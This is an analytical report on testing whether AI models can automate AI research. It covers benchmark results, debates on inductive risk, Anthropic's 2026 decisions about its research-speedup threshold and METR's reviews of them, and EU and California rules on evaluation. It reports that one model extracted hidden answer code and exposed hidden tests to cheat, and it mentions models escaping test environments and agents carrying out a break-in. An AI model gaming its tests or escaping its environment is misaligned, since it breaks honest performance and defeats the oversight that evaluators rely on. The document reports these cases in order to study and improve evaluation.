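The models failed both when they had to think of SDPO themselves and when they were told the method, which is about as large a hint as a model can get. A lack of ideas might explain the first failure, but the second means they must also have had trouble carrying ideas out. Failure with this much help is the strongest kind of evidence that a model can't do a task. The evidence would be stronger still if a person had tried to rebuild SDPO under the same conditions, since people also often fall short of published results when they work in unfamiliar code.

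InnovationEval makes it very unlikely that Sol or Fable 5 could reliably invent something as good as SDPO from 3,000 GPU-hours, but it doesn't rule out occasional success. A model that succeeded on average once in 50 attempts would almost certainly fail a single attempt, but would have an 87% chance of at least one success in 100. A large AI company could afford 100 attempts at thousands of dollars each. The inflated write-ups are a more serious obstacle than the cost, because someone would have to find a real discovery among as many as 99 write-ups of failed attempts that also describe one.

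The comparison with people is incomplete too. Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had succeeded, and most researchers who try to invent a training method don't produce one as good. In *RE-Bench*, an older set of AI research tasks, human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, and only 24% matched or exceeded the reference solution. An AI system could therefore fail to match one of the better recent papers and still be as good as many human researchers.

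InnovationEval is also weak evidence of how models perform when they work with people. Fable 5 couldn't invent a training method alone, but in METR's pilot it helped people speed up a training script considerably more than Opus 4.6 did. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reports that Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a loosely written prompt. Sol had to find the right configuration, choose the chips, start the training and check that it was running properly. This success in real use involved following a known procedure, so it is consistent with Sol's failure to invent a new one.

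TasteVal, a benchmark described by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 476*, gave a more favourable result on choosing experiments. The model receives a fixed research problem, designs experiments and interprets the results. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the human experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be small. TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem and, unlike InnovationEval, doesn't require an invention that matches a successful paper.

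So a company could take InnovationEval as good evidence that its models in mid-2026 could not replace its research staff, but it couldn't rule out that they were speeding the staff up. Lifland and colleagues take METR's estimate of doubled progress at Anthropic as a sign of large AI-driven acceleration, and a poor result on InnovationEval doesn't contradict that. Owen and Bye themselves consider progress exceptionally fast and plan to repeat the test.

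### Should an evaluator give a verdict or a probability?

After a test like this, an evaluator may want to write that the model can't automate AI research. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether a scientist can make such a statement without first deciding how bad it would be to be wrong.

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't accept a hypothesis without making a value judgment. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide whether it is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. In his example, we should want far more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. By the same reasoning, an evaluator should want more evidence before declaring a dangerous research ability absent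 than before declaring a harmless one absent.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject the hypotheses themselves. He pointed out that the same hypothesis can matter to many decisions. For example, the evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus might be strong enough to justify giving it to animals but not to children, so no single standard for accepting the hypothesis suits both decisions.

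AI companies face the same difficulty. In the earlier example with three safeguards, extra logging was justified at a 2% chance of danger and a pause at 25%. If the evaluator reports a 19% chance, the company can add the logging and continue development. If the evaluator reported only "dangerous" or "not dangerous", the company would either pause unnecessarily or go without the logging.

Rudner had expected this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 19% is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 19%, and must again decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence in something is different from accepting a further claim about that confidence. This seems right, since a forecaster can say 19% without first settling whether the true figure might be 18%. But his answer doesn't explain how an evaluator should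 handle the many choices that come before the final number.

Heather Douglas discussed those choices in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). One of her examples was research into whether dioxin, a toxic chemical, causes cancer in rats. Experts who looked at the same slides of rat livers at different times disagreed about how many showed tumours, because some slides were borderline. Counting borderline slides as tumours makes people less likely to underestimate the danger, while leaving them out makes unnecessary regulation less likely. Either choice changes the data before anyone calculates a probability. Douglas concluded that scientists must consider the consequences of error throughout their work, because they are as responsible as anyone else for harm they could have foreseen.

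Douglas also set a limit, which she developed in her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*. Values may help a scientist decide how much evidence is enough, but they must not replace it. For example, an evaluator may look harder for a dangerous ability because missing it would be terrible, but must not conclude that a model has the ability just because that conclusion would lead to better regulation.

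### When the test itself requires a judgement

METR (2026) faced the problem Douglas describes when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it added code to its submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR had to decide how to count these runs when it estimated Sol's time horizon, the length of tasks Sol can complete half the time.

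| How METR counts the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

No way of scoring a run in which the model cheated is neutral. Counting it as a failure understates the model's ability if the model could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success overstates that ability if it couldn't. Someone worried about underestimating the model would lean towards the estimate of 270 hours, and someone worried about overestimating it would lean towards 11 hours, although both estimates come from the same runs.

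METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement. It then judged, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. This comes close to satisfying both Jeffrey and Douglas, since readers can see how much the judgement about cheating matters and can substitute their own. A test may involve hundreds of such choices, so an evaluator can't publish alternative estimates for all of them. It can do so for the few that change the result most, and for the others it can at least say which error it was trying to avoid.

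Jeffrey's division of labour assumes that the people who receive a probability will use it responsibly. A company that doesn't want a delay may instead dismiss a 19% chance of danger, which is an argument for building caution into the evaluator's conclusion. The evaluator would still do better to report 19% and state plainly that this is high enough to justify safeguards if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If the evaluator reported 40% instead, the company would start to discount the evaluator's figures once it noticed that they ran high, and it would then also discount a 40% that the evaluator really meant.

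### Caution counted twice

In the speedup example, the evaluator's median estimate was 1.6 times the baseline rate. The 90th percentile was 2.2, which already allowed for an underestimate being nine times as harmful as an overestimate. Suppose the evaluator reports only the 2.2, and a manager mistakes it for the median. Assuming the same uncertainty around it, the manager raises it to what looks like the 90th percentile, which allows for the harm of an underestimate a second time.

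Each step multiplies the figure by e^(1.28 × 0.25), or about 1.38, so the manager plans for 1.6 × 1.38 × 1.38, or about 3.0. That is 2.56 standard deviations above the evaluator's median on the log scale, which leaves a 0.52% chance that the true speedup is higher. Planning for that figure makes sense only if underestimating does about 190 times (99.48 ÷ 0.52) as much harm as overestimating. Both people believed the ratio was nine, but the company acts as if it were 190, and its action probability falls from 10% to about 0.5%.

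If the threshold is double the baseline rate of progress, a company that allows once for a miss being worse than a false alarm should act when the median estimate is above 1.45 times the baseline. If it allows for this twice, it will act at anything above 1.05, when the model has probably made progress only about 5% faster. If a regulator then adds a third allowance of the same size, that would be right only if a miss were more than 16,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Even milder caution adds up quickly: using the 75th percentile is right if a miss is 3 times as bad, but using it twice is right only if a miss is about 10 times as bad.

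The same thing can happen with a pass-or-fail result. In the invented test numbers, a model that succeeds in the generous test has a 32% chance of being dangerous. If the evaluator reports only that the model succeeded, a manager may assume the test was realistic, in which case the chance would be 71%. The company might then halt development when the evidence justified only better security.

Companies have reasons to put caution in the test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of safety policies, quotes one developer's promise to use methods such as fine-tuning to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". The review gives this only half marks because the developer doesn't show that its efforts would match those of an attacker. That criticism is fair, and it shows why readers can't assume that a test is cautious just because it was meant to be. Some tests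 may err in either direction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is unclear whether evaluations of chemical and biological risks overestimate or underestimate those risks, partly because the evaluations usually test one AI tool at a time, while a real project might combine several.

The opposite mistake is to leave caution out altogether. An evaluator may report the median of 1.6 and expect the company to allow for the harm a miss could cause, while the company assumes the evaluator already has. The company then compares 1.6 with the threshold of 2 and waits, although there is a 19% chance that the model is over the threshold and a 10% chance would be enough to justify acting.

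Both mistakes become less likely if the evaluator states what kind of figure it reports and how it ran the test. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test configuration unless it explains how the tester tried to bring out the ability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), which is about AI hacking, proposes that developers publish each result as a lower bound, along with the test conditions.

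A pass mark can also hide caution, because someone chose it with one error in mind. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Hu (2026) reanalysed runs from eight benchmarks and found that scoring each run as a pass or a fail hid much of the difference between models. In one repeated test, models that tied on passes differed more than tenfold on the underlying quantity. If the evaluator publishes that quantity, a company that fears misses and one that fears false alarms can each set its own pass mark.

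However, a company can't tell from a lower bound alone how far above it the model's true ability might be. Two models could fail to beat the baseline, one after an hour with a poor prompt and the other after a month of expert elicitation, and the company should be far more worried about the first. The evaluator usually knows best how hard it tried, so it should also estimate the probability that someone who tried harder would succeed.

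## What happened when Anthropic's models neared its threshold in 2026?

In February 2026 Anthropic published the first risk report under its rewritten safety policy, which rated the risk from automated research as "very low". By November it had raised that rating to low, told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, and then told investors that it had met its own threshold. METR examined the company's evidence during this period, so this is the best-documented case of a developer deciding whether it has crossed an AI research threshold.

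### A small survey in February

The February assessment mainly covered Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 could do long software engineering tasks to a high standard, and its staff already used it heavily for coding and generating data. But the company thought the model was far from able to fully automate research in key fields. Its evidence included a small survey of staff about how they used the model.

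In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that the risk was very low but rejected Anthropic's argument for that conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It thought the survey had too few respondents, poorly framed questions and answer options that were too coarse. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

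A yes-or-no survey can hide a lot of doubt. If 15 employees each think there is a 30% chance that a model could do a colleague's job, all 15 will answer no, and the result will look unanimous. The small sample adds to the problem, because even if 18% of all staff would answer yes, 15 people chosen at random would all answer no about 5% of the time.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Because the survey was small, this makes the staff look noticeably more confident that the model falls short.

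A larger problem was that Anthropic's argument was about full automation. METR objected that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it, and that this speedup could contribute to the same dangers. The policy in force in February had a threshold for speed, which was two years of progress in one year. Evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace researchers therefore did not settle whether Anthropic was near that threshold.

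METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 came out. METR's tests suggested that the model couldn't do the research, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated a key field. The lack of reports is weaker evidence when the field is AI research than when it is, say, chemistry, because the developer would probably be the first to automate AI research and might not announce it.

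METR recommended a larger survey with more detailed answers, and more use of leading indicators, which can show a speedup before its results appear in finished models. It also wrote an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August, covered February to July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software. In the report, Anthropic judged that AI was significantly speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

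Anthropic rated the risk as low, but the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the rating as made with noticeably less conviction, because the company's best task-based tests had saturated. In February, Anthropic had foreseen that its existing methods would stop distinguishing between models, and it hoped to develop new ones. By August, it relied more on estimates of how fast it was progressing, which are harder to check than test scores.

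Anthropic also had to work out what had caused the speedup. Zinner quotes the company as fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the speedup in 2025, but it also believed that its models had been "a key factor in the faster trends continuing" through July. Both can be true, because a new training method might start a burst of progress that would normally fade as researchers used up the easy gains, and AI help might keep it going.

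We can't tell from evidence about individual researchers whether Anthropic was right about the factor of two. Kwa (2026) started from the company's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line was worth as much as before, every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Even if those assumptions are correct, Anthropic could still be right, because doubling researchers' output less than doubles the pace of overall progress.

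### The private version

Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a factor just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". It expressed less doubt in the public version.

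METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.6, and nobody can measure the rate of progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

Anthropic had a reason to choose the lower description, since it suspected that its estimate was too high. But it could have reported the estimate, the suspicion and the chance that the true figure was above two. Instead, it reported only which side of the threshold its estimate fell on, which made a close call look clearer than it was.

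METR wrote in November that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, but it did not mean that they probably had. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

Anthropic's next safety report, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, again rated the risk as low. The company judged the model to be well below its human researchers and engineers, and thought the model's ability to speed up research was in line with current trends. METR's outside tests were consistent with this. But if the current trend was already close to double the old one, a model could be on trend and still take Anthropic over its threshold.

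Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points in the August report without changing its conclusions. He also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, had the authority to request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

### METR's assessment of progress at Anthropic

On 5 November METR also published a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The August report described the company's position in mid-July, while this assessment ran to October. Mowshowitz quotes METR as calling its access unprecedented. METR saw measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the amount of compute used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model, and it interviewed staff.

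The main measurement METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports an estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR also considered evidence it couldn't publish, and judged that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

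| Source | Speedup | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public August report | Less than 2 | Leading indicators up to July |
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 | One leading indicator |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | Anthropic's estimate in late September |
| Anthropic, Haiku system card | About 1.7 | AECI, without the newest internal models |
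| METR, November | About 1.9 | AECI, with the newest internal models |
| METR, November | About 2 (1.3 to 3) | METR's overall judgement |

These figures don't independently confirm one another, because most come from Anthropic's own data and two use the same index. They also concern well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which sounds as if everything about them was improving at that pace. If models are improving more slowly at choosing research directions than at well-specified tasks, the index will overstate progress on the part of research that is hardest to automate.

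METR thinks AI automation probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Cotra reads the assessment as saying that the faster pace may have begun for a mix of reasons, but that AI is probably the large majority of the reason it continues. Anthropic wrote something similar in August. But METR had no decisive public evidence for its view, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

Anthropic's staff informally reported about a twelvefold speedup from internal models. If they overstated it as much as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, the true figure would be about eightfold, still close to Cotra's rough estimate of tenfold. But nobody has checked how much they overstated the speedup.

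The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz had expected something like METR's result. He argues that the companies had been describing such a speedup for months, and that people who were surprised should ask why they hadn't believed it.

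### How the choice of models changes the trend

The 1.9 figure depends on which models are included in the trend. Mowshowitz accepts that a reader who saw only the public models could argue that scores jumped once, when the Mythos models arrived, and otherwise rose at the old rate. He thinks the internal models' scores rule that out.

A company might get a jump by training a larger model, but it can't repeat the same jump the next year, whereas a faster trend keeps adding progress. After METR's assessment came out, dprkay redrew METR's graph several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026). Dprkay agreed that a jump alone doesn't fit the scores, but found that a jump at Mythos fits them quite well if the trend is 1.63 times as steep afterwards.

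A one-time jump can look like a faster trend. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year and then rises 29 points in one year. If the whole rise is due to the trend, progress is 1.9 times as fast. If 4 of the 29 points came from a single jump, the trend is 25 points a year, or about 1.7 times the old rate. With only a few models a year, it is hard to tell from the scores which is right. Dprkay also expects a long delay between a model's arrival and its effect on research. If so, the newest models in the graph could not yet have benefited much from the ones just before them.

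Another objection is that the pace of progress did double, but AI may not have caused it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous blogger, points out that the pace at OpenAI also roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents at the time, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Perhaps large-scale training in reasoning produced its gains later at Anthropic.

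This fits Anthropic's own view that AI did not start the speedup. It is harder to reconcile with the view that AI sustained the speedup, because OpenAI's faster pace in 2024 also continued, apparently without much help from AI. The public scores alone don't refute this explanation, but METR may have good evidence against it in material it could not publish.

The cause matters because Anthropic compares its progress with both the fastest rate it has observed without significant AI contributions and the rate it would expect without them. To reach the threshold, the pace must be at least twice that fastest observed rate, and higher still if something other than AI has also sped up progress.

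| What explains the rise from 1 to 1.9 | Expected pace without AI | Pace the threshold requires | Has a pace of 1.9 crossed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI | 1 | 2 | Just short |
| Mostly AI | 1.2 | 2.4 | No |
| Only better training methods | 1.9 | 3.8 | Far from it |

So someone can believe that progress at Anthropic has doubled and still deny that the company has met the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met it, but her summary of the condition compares progress only with the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much. By that comparison, twice the earlier rate would be enough, and other causes of the speedup matter only in judging whether automation is a plausible explanation.

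### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before METR published, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR could state its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

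The redacted material includes forecasts for future models, an analysis of possible bottlenecks and METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing speedup to AI. Readers would need these to judge how long the acceleration might last. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the one it was allowed to make. He may be right, but METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

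Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the confidential details might help other AI companies speed up. This is a reasonable concern for a company that fears a race. If the evidence showed which training methods had worked best, publishing it could help less careful developers catch up and so cause some of the harm the threshold is meant to warn about. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. To its credit, Anthropic let an outside group see the evidence and publish a conclusion less reassuring than its own.

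The dispute is partly about who else should see the full version. Mowshowitz wishes Anthropic had redacted less but would accept the redactions if that were the only way to get the assessment. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Officials could then examine the evidence without revealing it to rivals, as long as they kept it confidential. They would still need people with METR's expertise to interpret it.

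### From "may imminently meet" to "have met"

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe the same uncertainty to investors. Zinner compares three versions of its filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

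In the version of 10 November, Anthropic announced, partly on the basis of forecasts, that it had met the threshold. It also deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accuses Anthropic of gaslighting readers about automated research in the safety report it had issued a day earlier.

Under Anthropic's policy, a forecast can count toward the threshold, so the company needn't wait for a doubling to appear in benchmark scores. A forecast is harder to check than a score, though. Zinner notes that the company didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. He also found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and the implications, and that more reports would follow.

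The forecast clause makes the August decision harder to defend. If one indicator stood at 1.97 in July and progress was still speeding up, Anthropic had some reason to expect a doubling soon, even if it hadn't observed one. Anthropic could answer that it thought its estimate was too high, and that the other conditions, about automation and further acceleration, were also uncertain. These are reasons to doubt that it expected a doubling, but they don't make expecting one unreasonable.

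### Was "not crossed" the cheaper call?

In August Anthropic treated the threshold as not crossed. Whether this choice had the lower expected harm depends on the chance that it was wrong and on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. If there was a 30% chance that the company had crossed the threshold, "not crossed" had the lower expected harm only if a miss did less than about 2.3 times as much harm as a false alarm (0.7 ÷ 0.3). At 50%, a miss would have to do less harm than a false alarm.

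| Chance that Anthropic had crossed the threshold | "Not crossed" is cheaper if the cost ratio is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 40% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1 |

Neither METR nor Anthropic published such a probability, but METR's range for October allows a rough guess. If 1.3 to 3 is a 90% interval and the uncertainty is lognormal, the median is 1.97 and the chance of a speedup over 2 from all causes is about 48%. If AI's own contribution was 1.7, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters estimate, with the same uncertainty, the chance that AI alone had at least doubled the pace of progress is about 26%. Both chances would be somewhat lower for July if progress sped up between then and October.

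A 20% to 40% chance that the models had crossed the threshold would fit the researchers' views, since most of them leaned against a crossing but METR still found it plausible. At a 20% chance, a company should act as if it had crossed the threshold unless a miss would do less than 4 times as much harm as a false alarm. At 40%, that figure falls to 1.5 times. So even if most of the researchers were right to answer "probably not", Anthropic could have been wrong to act on that answer.

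The relative harm of the two errors is harder to estimate. A false alarm would have done Anthropic fairly little harm, since it could probably have kept training and selling models while it hurried its planned safeguards. The harm from a miss depends on how much Anthropic held back on safeguards because it thought it was below the threshold. If its staff were already building them as fast as they could, a different verdict in August would have changed little inside the company.

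Anthropic's strongest defence is that it treats the doubling as an early warning of compounding research, not as the danger itself. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, whether or not they had crossed the threshold. On this view, declaring the threshold crossed a few months late did little harm.

But a warning has to come early to be useful. The low risk from July's models also doesn't show that the models they were helping to build would be low-risk. Eighty-eight days after the August report, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. At twice the baseline rate, that is enough time for almost six months of ordinary progress. During those 88 days, governments and other outsiders had only the statement that the speedup was below two.

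Anthropic could have shortened that delay without changing its verdict by publishing the 1.97 figure in August along with its doubts about it. Keeping secrets from rivals is a weak explanation for leaving the figure out, since METR published it in November under an agreement that let Anthropic redact it.

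## Which test settings should be the default for which audience?

A company's safeguards committee, a regulator, a forecaster and a newspaper reader may use the same test for different decisions. Settings that suit one can mislead another. The wording of a result can also mislead, as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" may have done in August. Existing rules partly cover how companies should test and whom they should inform, but they don't set defaults for each audience.

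### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed requirements. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can follow the Code or show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's drafters expected its *Safety & Security Chapter* to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, those with the most advanced models.

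The chapter requires state-of-the-art elicitation and sets two minimums. Evaluators must get at least as much out of a model as potential misusers could, and they must at least match the tools and scaffolding the model will have in its expected use. The first minimum suggests a generous test setting and the second a realistic one, but a company could probably satisfy both with a single generous test. For AI research, the two minimums may be the same anyway, because the company itself is the most likely user and Google doubts that anyone else would try harder to elicit the model's capabilities.

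Evaluators must also have enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and enough engineering help to fix bugs and refusals that lower a score. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Outside evaluators should get adequate resources too. A company can go without outside evaluators only if it can't find qualified ones or if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

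When a company releases a model, it must send the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules, a report on how it elicited the model's capabilities and how the scores compare across test settings. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's work from each relevant test. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary.

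Signatories must minimise the risk of under-elicitation during the test, then add a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation. This is reasonable if the margin covers only what a good test might still have missed, but with a larger margin they correct for the same under-elicitation twice. The AI Office can check for this because signatories have to explain their margin.

Automated AI research is not one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, but it falls partly under one of them, loss of control, which can arise when models create or improve other models autonomously. Research that AI speeds up but people still direct fits that description less well. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the AI Office presented a review of developments that covered the automation of AI research.

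Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. But Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that companies don't have to disclose what they count as a conclusive test, or why they stopped testing. Companies that sign the Code must keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and hand over this information on request, which narrows the gap. But the AI Office has to know what to request, and the public doesn't see the information.

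### California's law and the companies' own promises

California's SB 53 has no rule on elicitation. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define an adequate assessment, prescribe test methods or forbid the release of a model that fails. A company could therefore give a model half an hour on one chip in its tests and still comply, if its framework allowed that.

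The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that published a failure in a realistic test and hid a success in a generous one might break this rule. However, the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers mass casualties or at least a billion dollars in damage from weapons, crimes committed by AI or loss of control, and does not include faster AI research.

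Developers must also summarise the risks of using their models internally, normally every three months, but these summaries go only to California's Office of Emergency Services. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The change matters for AI research because most of it happens inside companies. Incident reports don't fill the gap. The law did not apply to the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

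AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted transparency laws for the most powerful models. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to rules that may not work. But it concludes that the state needs stronger independent testing and a response to self-improving AI.

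California holds companies to their own frameworks, so the content of those frameworks matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve of them in December 2025 on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. On elicitation, a promise to avoid underestimating models earned only half marks. The grades cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic and Google have since rewritten their policies.

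The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had described at least some of the elicitation methods they used in tests, while Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had mentioned none. Even the better reports had gaps. OpenAI listed several techniques without specifying which tests used them. Google DeepMind reported 43 runs of 45 minutes for some research tests and 16 runs of two hours for others. Both add up to about 32 hours, but a model that needs an hour to solve a task would fail all 43 short runs.

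### A developer's committee deciding on safeguards

The committee decides which safeguards to add and when. For logging and better security, a miss usually does much more harm than a false alarm, so the default should be a generous test. A pause is so disruptive that the committee should normally also want a success in a realistic setting first.

For AI research, a generous test should give the model the resources the company would spend on an important project of its own. The evaluator should add compute and time until the score stops rising or a success would cost more than it was worth. The model should have internet access, but through a monitored connection that blocks known solutions. The Washington policy institute CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that safe tests should not reproduce real conditions perfectly, because many models have recently escaped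 from test environments.

The evaluator should first test the model without hints, then add the hints that staff would routinely give. The evaluator can show the model its scores on practice data, but should base the result on a hidden test. A hundred attempts is a sensible default, because a model that succeeds 3% of the time then has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Besides the scores, the committee needs the evaluator's estimates of the probability that the model has the ability, not adjusted for how harmful a miss would be, and the probability that a team that tried harder would find it.

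### A regulator or outside reviewer

A regulator or reviewer decides whether to accept the company's conclusion. Accepting a false reassurance usually does more harm than asking an unnecessary question, although the reverse may be true if the regulator is about to take a model off the market.

The reviewer should repeat part of the company's generous test with the same compute, internet access and feedback, then change one setting at a time to see which settings affect the conclusion. The reviewer should test the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals aren't mistaken for inability. The reviewer also needs the logs of every attempt, including those the company left out of its average. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best outside assessments of AI companies rely too little on non-public information compared with audits in older industries. It proposes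 four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that could withstand deception. A review should state which level it reached.

No test shows how much of its research a company has automated. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting on matters such as how companies divide their compute and how often they let AI make high-stakes decisions. A regulator could then notice that a company relies heavily on a model that was judged unable to do research.

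### Forecasters and researchers

People who study the pace of progress need results they can compare over time, so they should test every model in the same way, with no hints, a frozen copy of the web, the same practice feedback and a fixed number of attempts. Underestimating is generally no worse for them than overestimating, so they should use the median estimate.

Testing at a single time budget can hide progress, because newer models often make better use of extra time. Suppose an older model scores 20% with 8 hours and 22% with 64 hours, while a newer one scores 25% and 50%. The newer model leads by only 5 points at 8 hours and by 28 points at 64. But if researchers give each new model more time, they can't tell how much of a higher score comes from the model and how much from the extra time. They should therefore test each model at several budgets and publish every score.

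They should also report the model's version, the date, the tools, the cost and the uncertainty. Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for such details. Companies make forecasts too, since the Code requires signatories to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. The Code permits a range of dates or a probability distribution, and either is more useful to other forecasters than a single date.

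### The press and the public

Which error is worse for the public depends on the decision. A voter considering a new law may lose more from a missed danger, because laws take years to pass. Someone about to hand their work to a model loses more from an overestimate.

News reports should lead with results from a realistic setting and name the user it represents. For a story about office work, the test should use the ordinary product, with the internet access and help an office worker would have, and the report should give the average of several attempts. For a story about automated AI research, the relevant user is an AI company with thousands of chips, so a test of the ordinary product would be misleading.

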